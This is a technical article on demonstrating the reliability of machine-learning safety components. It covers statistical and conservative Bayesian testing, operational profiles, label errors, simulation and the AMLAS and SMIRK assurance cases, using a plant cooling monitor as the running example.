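After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure. The assessor can add other evidence, but they found that it is usually too weak to make up for the missing test hours. For example, if a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. To believe after a thousand hours of testing that the program will run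 for a million hours without failing, the assessor must have more or less believed it before the test.

They recommended designing plants so that nobody needs such reliability from software. British nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Salako and Zhao report that the Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of 1 in 1,000 for its software-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired backup. Showing 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, a large test but a feasible one if a computer can generate the demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

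The plant's monitor is far from these limits because the trip backs it up. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing even their one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days. The plant's monitor is similar, because a computer can replay a slow cooling failure in seconds. But the test needs 598 different failures to replay, and at one cooling failure a year the plant would take 598 years to produce them.

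### Starting from a prior belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. This tells owners what they want to know, which is how likely the monitor is to meet its limit. But nobody has a justified opinion about every possible failure rate, so assessors have to make up some details to complete the prior. When a test produces few failures or none, those details can determine the conclusion.

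In 2011, Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The assessor states an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the limit p, and a probability θ that the cars meet this goal. The assessor also states the lowest physically possible failure rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

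If the test shows no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test, so one that is barely too unreliable is the hardest to rule out. After n demands without failure, the probability that the system meets its limit is at least

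θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues took p as the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and set the goal a hundred times lower. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher than p. The conservative method requires 69 million if the prior belief that the cars meet the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

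The saving is smaller than it looks because an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet the goal is already at least 90% sure that they meet the much easier limit, so the test only has to raise that confidence to 95%. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the two kinds of confidence mean different things. No amount of successful testing can support a failure rate below ε, because the assessor has not said which rates below ε are more likely.

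Suppose the plant's goal is 1 miss in 2,000 demands, ten times better than the limit of 1 in 200. If the owner is 90% sure before testing that the monitor meets this goal, 166 demands without a miss are enough. If the owner is only 50% sure, it takes 653, more than the 598 that the classical test requires.

The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods and which take over when the learned part fails. Those subsystems are a reason to trust the whole car, but the plant's monitor is only the learned part. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to assess the learned part itself. They measure how often small changes to an input make a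 classifier go wrong and weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. This gives an error rate per input, which the plant's owner would still have to convert into misses per demand.

A single failure also greatly reduces confidence under this method. Suppose the owner has said only that the monitor is 90% likely to miss no more than 1 demand in 2,000. That allows for a 90% chance that the monitor is nearly perfect. One miss all but rules out a nearly perfect monitor, so in the worst case it removes almost all of the 90%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that if the assessor's beliefs divide the possible failure rates into only two ranges, no number of later successes can make up for one failure. The assessor also needs grounds for saying how likely it is that the system is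 nearly perfect.

In their example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor's prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor gives only a partial description of that prior, using three ranges of failure rate, the conservative method requires 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The conservative method can therefore require about ten times as much testing as an ordinary Bayesian calculation, even though the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with that calculation.

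Passing more tests can lower confidence in a system if the results may be correlated. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000 and wants to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. If this assessor allows any chance that the test results are positively correlated, successes raise confidence in the claim at first but eventually lower it, because a very long perfect record starts to suggest that the tests were all easy or that the testers failed to notice failures. Assessors in this position gain more from checking how the tests were made than from running more of them.

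### Where the demands can come from

The plant's owner needs examples of several hundred independent cooling failures, but the plant has one a year. The rest have to come from simulation, staged tests or other plants.

Simulation supplies the most test data. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. Simulated demands can be counted directly in the formula if the tester draws them at random according to the operational profile and the simulator reproduces whatever makes the monitor fail. If the owner can't show that the simulator does this, the simulation can still support the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian argument.

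When failures are rare, most runs of a random simulation end without one. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes a way to simulate failures more often. The method replaces the perception system with a statistical model of its errors and learns to sample the errors that are likely to lead to an accident. The analyst then corrects the estimated failure rate for this oversampling. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that only perception errors are random, so braking, for instance, always works the same way. The estimate can only be as accurate as the error model.

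In a staged test, engineers deliberately cause the dangerous condition, for example by partly closing a valve in the cooling circuit. The sensors and the physics are real, but the engineers stage only faults they know how to stop, and they choose which of those to run. If half the staged tests take place during start-up and only a tenth of real cooling failures do, the overall miss rate in the tests is not the miss rate in operation.

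*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and records successes and failures separately for each combination. It then weights the results by how often each combination occurs. Applying this method to a detector of people and vehicles revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

Suppose the plant's 598 test demands include 98 during start-up and the monitor misses none. The start-up results alone support only a miss rate below 3%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 200 (0.5%) separately for each of eight situations, the owner would need 4,784 test demands, 598 for each.

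In shadow running, the monitor runs in the real plant or vehicle but nobody acts on its output, so its inputs are genuine and its mistakes do no harm. This is a good way to measure false alarms, because the plant runs without a cooling failure almost all the time. Measuring misses this way is slow, because one plant would contribute only one demand a year. Somebody would also have to record every cooling failure that the monitor didn't report.

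Shadow running gathers evidence faster across a fleet. The 140 trains in the earlier example, each meeting one dangerous obstacle a year, would produce the 299 demands needed for a 1% limit in a little over two years. The model would have to stay the same throughout, which developers may find hard to accept if they have a better version after six months.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles such a change would require in their example. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version has to drive another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million. That is far more than the old version drove, because the old version had a strong prior belief behind it and the new one has only the assessor's opinion that it is no worse.

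The plant's owner will probably have to combine failure data from several sources. Suppose similar plants have records of 40 real cooling failures, the engineers stage 60 more, and a simulator generates another 498. The monitor reports all 598. The real failures alone support a claim that the miss rate is below 7.2%, and adding the staged ones lowers that bound to 3%. The claim of 1 in 200 therefore depends on the 498 simulated failures, and on the owner's reasons for believing the monitor would do as well on real ones.

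## From the test set to real operation

If a monitor reports all 598 demands in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.5% on demands like those in the test. The plant's owner needs the same claim for the cooling failures that will happen at the plant, and that claim depends on several further assumptions. The test must contain each kind of failure in the right proportion, and the engineers must have judged correctly what was happening in each run. The plant must stay within the conditions that the test covered. If some of the failures came from a simulator, real ones must be no harder to recognise. Engineers can't detect a mistake in any of these assumptions from the count of misses.

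### The mix of conditions

Suppose a detector at a freight yard misses 0.2% of the people who enter the danger zone by day and 1% of those who enter at night. Its overall miss rate is

share by day × 0.2% + share at night × 1%

| People entering by day | People entering at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.84% |

The model is the same in every row. It would meet a limit of 0.5% only at sites where no more than 37.5% of the people enter at night.

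The shares in the formula are the operational profile. For a miss rate, they have to be shares of demands, not of hours. A yard may be dark half the time but have few people in it at night. At the plant, start-up takes few hours but may account for many cooling failures. Sensor logs show how long the plant spends in start-up, but only a record of past failures shows how often cooling fails during start-up, and that record is short. If 4 of 20 recorded failures happened during start-up, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models working together, estimates the profile from a usage log and carries the uncertainty in that estimate through to the final result.

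Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how to build a test set for obstacle detection on trains that reflects how often conditions occur in real operation. Engineers list the features of a railway line, such as curves, signals and weather, and state how often each occurs and which depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, such as a sharp curve with fog and a red signal, so engineers don't have to guess it. The tester draws test cases at random according to these probabilities. Combinatorial testing, a common method for conventional software, instead tries the combinations about equally often, however rare they are in reality.

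Testers can also reweight existing results by multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share in real operation. Wiesbrock warns that this changes the statistical significance of the results, and the loss can be large. Suppose 98 of the plant's 598 test demands occur during start-up, as in the earlier example, but half of its real cooling failures do. The monitor missed nothing, so its reweighted miss rate is still zero, but the 98 start-up demands only rule out miss rates above 3%, and they carry half the weight. The test therefore supports an overall limit of 1.5%, three times what the owner needs.

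The average miss rate can also be acceptable when some groups are much less protected than others. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector may miss no more than 1 person in 100 million. If two groups are the same size, it roughly meets this limit by missing 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. Wiesbrock argues that the developer must then meet the limit for each group separately.

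### Separate estimates for each situation

CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, turns the separate counts for each combination of conditions, or situation, into an estimate. For r successes and s failures, it calculates

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

Here a is the success rate that the assessor assumes before seeing any results, 0.5 by default. The formulas come from Subjective Logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. Before any results, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate equals a. As results accumulate, a matters less.

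The table shows how well the detector they tested found people in a public set of driving images.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector did far worse in fog at dawn or dusk, but 22 results are too few to show precisely how much worse. An ordinary Bayesian calculation gives a range of about 10% to 44% for the true recall in those conditions. An assurance case would have to use the lower end of that range, not the 25% estimate.

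Weighting the situations by how often they occur also gave 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the images. The two averages agree because the weights came from the same images as the results. The weighting changes the average only when users replace those weights with the mix of situations at their own site. If a fifth of the people at a site appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, expected recall would fall to 57%.

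During operation, it may be unclear exactly which situation the system is in, so CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. Mistakes about the situation distort the estimates most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately recorded some clear-day results as fog at dawn, even a few visibly raised the estimate for fog.

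The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, which encourages engineers to define situations narrowly. But ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most of them would have hardly any data. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS still gives an expected recall of 33% for that situation, entirely because of its starting assumption. The count also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one standing in front of the car.

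Herd and colleagues had to choose their situations from the weather and lighting labels that came with the images. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the accident instead. For a self-parking car, it traces a collision with a pedestrian back to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor lighting and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with evidence about the model and its data. As the car moves, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the network returns an expected performance and a variance. The method gives a safety reason for including each condition, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

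### The Reliability Assessment Model

Even "clear, daytime" covers images of very different difficulty. The Reliability Assessment Model, which Dong and colleagues published in its full form in 2022 after a first version in 2021, divides the inputs much more finely. It splits the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The probability that the model misclassifies the next input is then

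λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The method needs a trained classifier and a labelled dataset that reflects real use. It produces an estimate of λ and an upper bound.

In the worked example, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier sorts the points into two classes. The assessor goes through four steps.

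1. Find the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. Cells 0.004 wide divide the square into 250 × 250, or 62,500.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. The method spreads every data point into a small hump and adds up the humps, so cells near many data points get more weight.
3. Try random points in each cell and count the share that the classifier gets wrong. The correct answer is the label of the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct. If the cell contains conflicting labels, the method assumes that the classifier is always wrong there.
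4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its weight and add up the results, along with their uncertainties.

This gave an estimated failure rate of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong. On a second, sparser dataset, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the test points also reflect real use, the test error measures the same quantity as λ, and a tenfold difference needs a better explanation. The rule for empty cells probably accounts for part of it. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the rule treats that answer as correct and counts no failures. Dong and colleagues recognise that the rule fails in regions where the classifier does worse than random guessing.

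The reported upper bound also needs checking. It is 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives that result only if the values listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

The method assumes that inputs are evenly distributed within each cell and that errors in the separate estimates are independent. It also assumes that the dataset reflects real use. Training data often does not, because developers tend to collect similar amounts for each category. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated examples, with advice from people who know the application.

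A bigger problem is that real inputs have too many possible cells to test. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so splitting each number's range in half would already produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second neural network to compress each image to a few numbers and estimate the weights in that smaller space. They then turn the compressed data back into images, take a sample of these and test small random changes to their pixels. The result is a weighted average over the surroundings of images already in the dataset, so it doesn't account for objects unlike anything in the dataset. The stated uncertainty covers the choice of sample but not errors in the weights.

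Dong and colleagues tried this version on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. A hazard analysis showed that misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to it. The estimated failure rate stabilised as they sampled more images, and it was lower for a detector trained on deliberately altered images, a technique called adversarial training.

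The second case was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the detector's average precision in the test from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates showed that it could make the robot less reliable. The comparison is useful for choosing between models, but it is incomplete evidence for a safety target because the estimates cover only how the detector classifies objects, not whether it locates them correctly or detects them in time.

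The plant's monitor has the same problem with high-dimensional inputs. Reading twenty sensors once a second for ten minutes produces 12,000 numbers. Engineers could summarise them in a few quantities, such as how fast the temperature is rising, but they would have to show that the summary keeps the features of the data that make the monitor fail.

More recent work has applied operational profiles to language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). In that evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed its estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative because nobody had measured what users ask.

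### Wrong labels

A label is the answer that testers treat as correct, but the people or software assigning it can make mistakes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) re-examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public dataset for self-driving cars, and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. Its method for finding such errors overlooked up to 66% of them. Correcting badly labeled data could introduce more errors than it removed.

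The number of errors also depends on how strictly the checkers define them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. Whether an error counts as a missing box or a badly placed one depends on how much overlap the checkers require.

Missing labels make a detector's miss rate look too low. Suppose the annotators missed a person in the shadows. If the detector finds the person, the test records a false alarm, and a reviewer who checks it will find the labelling error. If the detector also misses the person, the test records nothing. Reviewing only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree therefore removes false alarms wrongly counted against the detector, but doesn't reveal the people whom both the annotators and the detector missed.

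For some monitors, nobody can observe the correct answer directly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor lets the plan go ahead, later recordings show whether that was safe. If it makes the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The same difficulty arises at the plant when an operator responds to an alarm and the temperature never rises.

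Another problem is that some logs don't record whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that even a conservative Bayesian calculation can be too optimistic if it treats the two types as the same. In one of their scenarios, restoring confidence after a single failure takes about a thousand times as many successes once the calculation separates them. If the log doesn't give the type, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest result.

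### Adding the gaps to the test result

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put several of these problems into one calculation. They consider a car's stop-sign detector, which may miss no more than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. They require 99.99% confidence and assume a test with 100,000 images of stop signs. Their upper limit on the rate of misses without a warning can be written as

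(t + l) × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the figure comes from | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | Upper bound on the miss rate in the test | Test results | To be determined |
| l | Share of wrong labels | Comparing the answers of several annotators | 0.1% |
| o | Share of use outside the operating domain | Fleet data and expert judgement | 0.05% |
| d | Share of misses that the car flags as doubtful | Test results, lower bound | 30% |
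| g | Share of out-of-domain use that the car recognises | Location data and expert judgement | 49.5% |

The calculation assumes that every wrong label hides a miss by the detector. This is pessimistic, but Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard for people to label also tend to be hard for the model. The calculation also assumes that the detector always fails outside its operating domain (public roads in Germany), because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside it. Strictly, the term 1 − o − d should be (1 − o) × (1 − d), but with these figures the difference is less than one in a million.

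Each addition changes how good the test result has to be.

| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted t, labels all correct | Highest permitted t, 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the operating domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also misses flagged as doubtful | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also out-of-domain use recognised by GPS | 0.25% | 0.15% |

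The detector must miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 signs if all labels are correct and there are no other gaps, but fewer than 64 if one label in a thousand is wrong. Under the same rule, a dataset with 18% wrong labels couldn't support any limit below 18%. Kläs and colleagues object to developers arguing instead that their labels are as good as is reasonably practicable, because making label errors negligible would usually cost far more than that standard requires.

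The plant's owner can use the same approach. Suppose 0.2% of cooling failures will happen outside the operating domain, for instance after technicians install a different type of pump. If these all count as misses, the monitor can miss no more than 0.3% of the rest, and the test must grow from 598 to 996 demands without a miss. Suppose also that in 0.1% of the test runs the engineers misjudged when the failure began, so that a late alarm may have counted as a success. The test then needs 1,492 demands without a miss.

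The owner would find it hard to recover any of this by flagging doubtful results. In the stop-sign example, the car flagged 85 of about 200 misses, which supports the 30%. But if a monitor passes its test without a miss, there are no misses from which to measure d. A flag also prevents harm only if a safe action follows. At the plant, it would give the operator one more signal to investigate.

The developers can include the benefit of GPS in the calculation because they can estimate how often it detects that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but would not estimate how often they work, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

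### Uncertainty wrappers

The flags for doubtful results can come from an uncertainty wrapper, a component that Kläs and a colleague introduced in 2019. The wrapper estimates how likely the model's answer is to be wrong in the current conditions, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Developers first choose factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree uses these factors to divide the test cases into groups with similar error rates. The developers then run the model on fresh data and calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each group. For a group of only 50 cases, the bound is 5.8% at 95% confidence, even if the model made no errors. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the model is being used outside its operating domain.

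*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an uncertainty estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence. The fresh data must therefore reflect real use, or the bounds will be wrong. The study also addresses a weakness of decision trees, whose estimates can jump when a measurement barely crosses a threshold.

The original wrapper judges each image separately. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a series of images of the same traffic sign. The extended wrapper uses the number of images, how many different answers the model has given, how often it gave the current one, and how certain it was each time. Multiplying the error probabilities of the separate images would be wrong, because dirt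 on the lens can spoil every image.

Software tools also support the argument about data quality. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) links an assurance case to the Python notebooks that data scientists use to analyse test data, so they can build the argument in the same place as the evidence.

### Synthetic data

The wrapper experiment also shows the uses and limits of synthetic data. Groß and colleagues wanted a realistic mix of weather, but their photographs had no weather information. They generated 2.7 million realistic settings from German weather records and street locations, then used software to add rain, haze, darkness and other defects to the photographs. This expanded their test set from 392 series of photographs to 329,280 images. The weather records make the mix of conditions realistic, but they don't show that the artificial rain affects the model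 as real rain would. The extra images also come from the same 392 series, so they provide little evidence of how the model would perform on other signs.

The underwater vehicle raises a similar doubt. Dong and colleagues collected its training images in a simulated pool and tested it in a simulated copy of their laboratory's tank. The pool and tank differed in size and layout, but both came from the same simulator. If the simulator makes murky water look too clear, it does so in both, and the test can't reveal the error. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence only if its realism can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and some tests take place in the real world.

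An obvious check is to recreate real events in the simulator, but comparing passes and misses may add nothing to what the real events already show. Suppose the plant's engineers recreate their 40 recorded cooling failures, and the monitor reports both the real and the simulated version every time. The real miss rate can exceed the simulated one only if the monitor misses some real failures that it catches in simulation. The 40 pairs include no such failure, so the share of such failures is below 7.2% at 95% confidence. The 40 real failures already supported a 7.2% limit on the real miss rate without any simulation.

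Comparing the monitor's scores on simulated and real failures could add some evidence. If each simulated failure scores nearly the same as its real counterpart, and both scores are far above the alarm threshold, a small error in the simulator is unlikely to make the monitor miss a real failure that it caught in simulation. The engineers would still have to explain why this should hold for faults that have never occurred at a real plant. If they can't, the owner could claim only the 7.2% and would have to rely more on the automatic trip. With 0.5% still set aside for the operator, the trip could fail on no more than about 1 demand in 770, instead of 1 in 100.

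## What engineering documentation adds

Even if the plant's monitor reports all 598 test demands, that score doesn't show whether the model in the control room is the one the engineers tested, why the limit is 0.5%, whether the developers had already seen the test data, or what they assumed about the plant's pumps. To find out, the owner needs requirements traced back to hazards, reasons for choosing the data, version logs and lists of assumptions. Engineers call these records process evidence because they describe how a team built a system, whereas a test measures how the system performs.

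### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for organising these records. It divides development into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a GSN template, which becomes part of the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

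| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements and the descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Requirements that developers can test a model against; results of checking those requirements | The model's requirements correctly express the component's safety requirements |
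| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements with reasons; three separate datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development |
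| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the descriptions of the system and its surroundings | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and software, and integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed |

In stage 1, the engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the number of signs the car will pass, the number of camera frames it gets of each, and its braking distance to derive three requirements. The detector must report a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the plant, this stage would contain the calculation behind the 0.5% limit.

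The stage 1 template also includes the explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements, though they may not have. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool whose developers used AMLAS and discovered a new hazard only after deployment. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis.

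Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into something developers can measure on a model. In the example, it replaces the three requirements from stage 1 with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates the signs. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must show that meeting the new requirement satisfies the original three, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that. A detector that finds the sign in only 90% of frames and makes no other mistakes can score 0.90, although stage 1 requires 95%. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that writing down both versions lets a reviewer compare them and find the error before anyone trains a model.

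In stage 3, the developers state what data they need and why. The data must be relevant to the place of use, cover the expected conditions, have accurate labels and contain enough examples of each class. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The log records these decisions, so a reviewer who distrusts the synthetic images can find out which results depend on them.

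The developers split the data into three sets. They train the model on the first, use the second to choose between candidates, and have no access to the third until the model is ready for release. The plant's owner needs a record of this separation, because the test score alone can't show whether the developers tuned the monitor on the 598 demands.

However, verification data produced according to AMLAS can't go directly into that calculation. Paterson and colleagues recommend including difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, more often than they occur in real use. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the plant's owner would also need a test set that follows the operational profile, or would have to reweight the results.

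The stage 4 development log records the reasons for choices such as the type of model and the starting point for training. In the example, the developers start with a network from a self-driving truck because trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. In stage 5, the verifiers test the finished model independently of the developers. They might increase artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that amount of fog with what the car is likely to encounter.

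Stage 6 deals with the difference between the tested model and the installed one. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. This can make the model perform worse, so the engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. At the plant, the owner could run the 598 demands on the control-room computer and record a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file. If anyone later changes the file, its new checksum will almost certainly differ from the recorded one.

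### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors, and they published the code, data and safety case. They chose easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed 34 artefacts, including documents, datasets and the model itself.

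The researchers began with two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else. From these they derived 12 requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians and 20 for its data. Before testing, reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and added two, which required the component to recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. Testing could not have revealed these omissions, because testers check a system against the requirements they have.

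A table in the safety case shows which data requirements support which component requirements. It has no column for one of the 20 data requirements, that the data must include examples of things that are not pedestrians. Borg and colleagues later call the lack of variety in these examples an important limitation, since nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless someone adds it.

The numbers in the requirements are less well justified than the requirements themselves. The component must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that SMIRK could meet it. The hazard analysis therefore explains why the component must recognise pedestrians, but not why 93% accuracy is safe enough.

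SMIRK met all its requirements on a verification set of 208,884 images. According to the data log, the pedestrians in those images are just three simulated people: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The set therefore provides far less evidence about pedestrians in general than one would expect from the number of images.

The detailed results also show a problem with detecting the road worker. SMIRK includes a runtime check that rejects detections unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Within 80 metres, this check reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About 2,600 of those misses were images of the road worker, presumably because nobody in the training data looked like him. The overall miss rate stayed within its 7% limit, so SMIRK passed. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most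 troublesome group, but the component missed children mainly beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. Readers can see this only because the paper reports results for each group.

The records also show what counted as a pass. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time but still hit the pedestrian twice, once when the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away. Both encounters counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking.

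Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, object that the argument is "huge" even for such restricted conditions, and that it is unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough. Borg and colleagues agree that it is large but call it complete. It is complete in the sense that it includes every artefact AMLAS asks for. But AMLAS doesn't list the ways a learned model can go wrong, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether the argument covers them all.

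The SMIRK project deliberately removed from its records most of the information about which partner had contributed what, because the companies involved were so worried about liability. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. A supplier selling a real monitor would have more to lose from a candid record, and so more reason to omit information.

### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

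Schnitzer and colleagues based their method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, on known problems with machine learning because the safe.trAIn project wanted a list to check its argument against. A concern is an underlying problem specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels. A team using the method selects the concerns that apply to its system and breaks each into specific goals. For each goal, it writes a verifiable requirement, which reviewers can judge as met or not met, and then collects the evidence.

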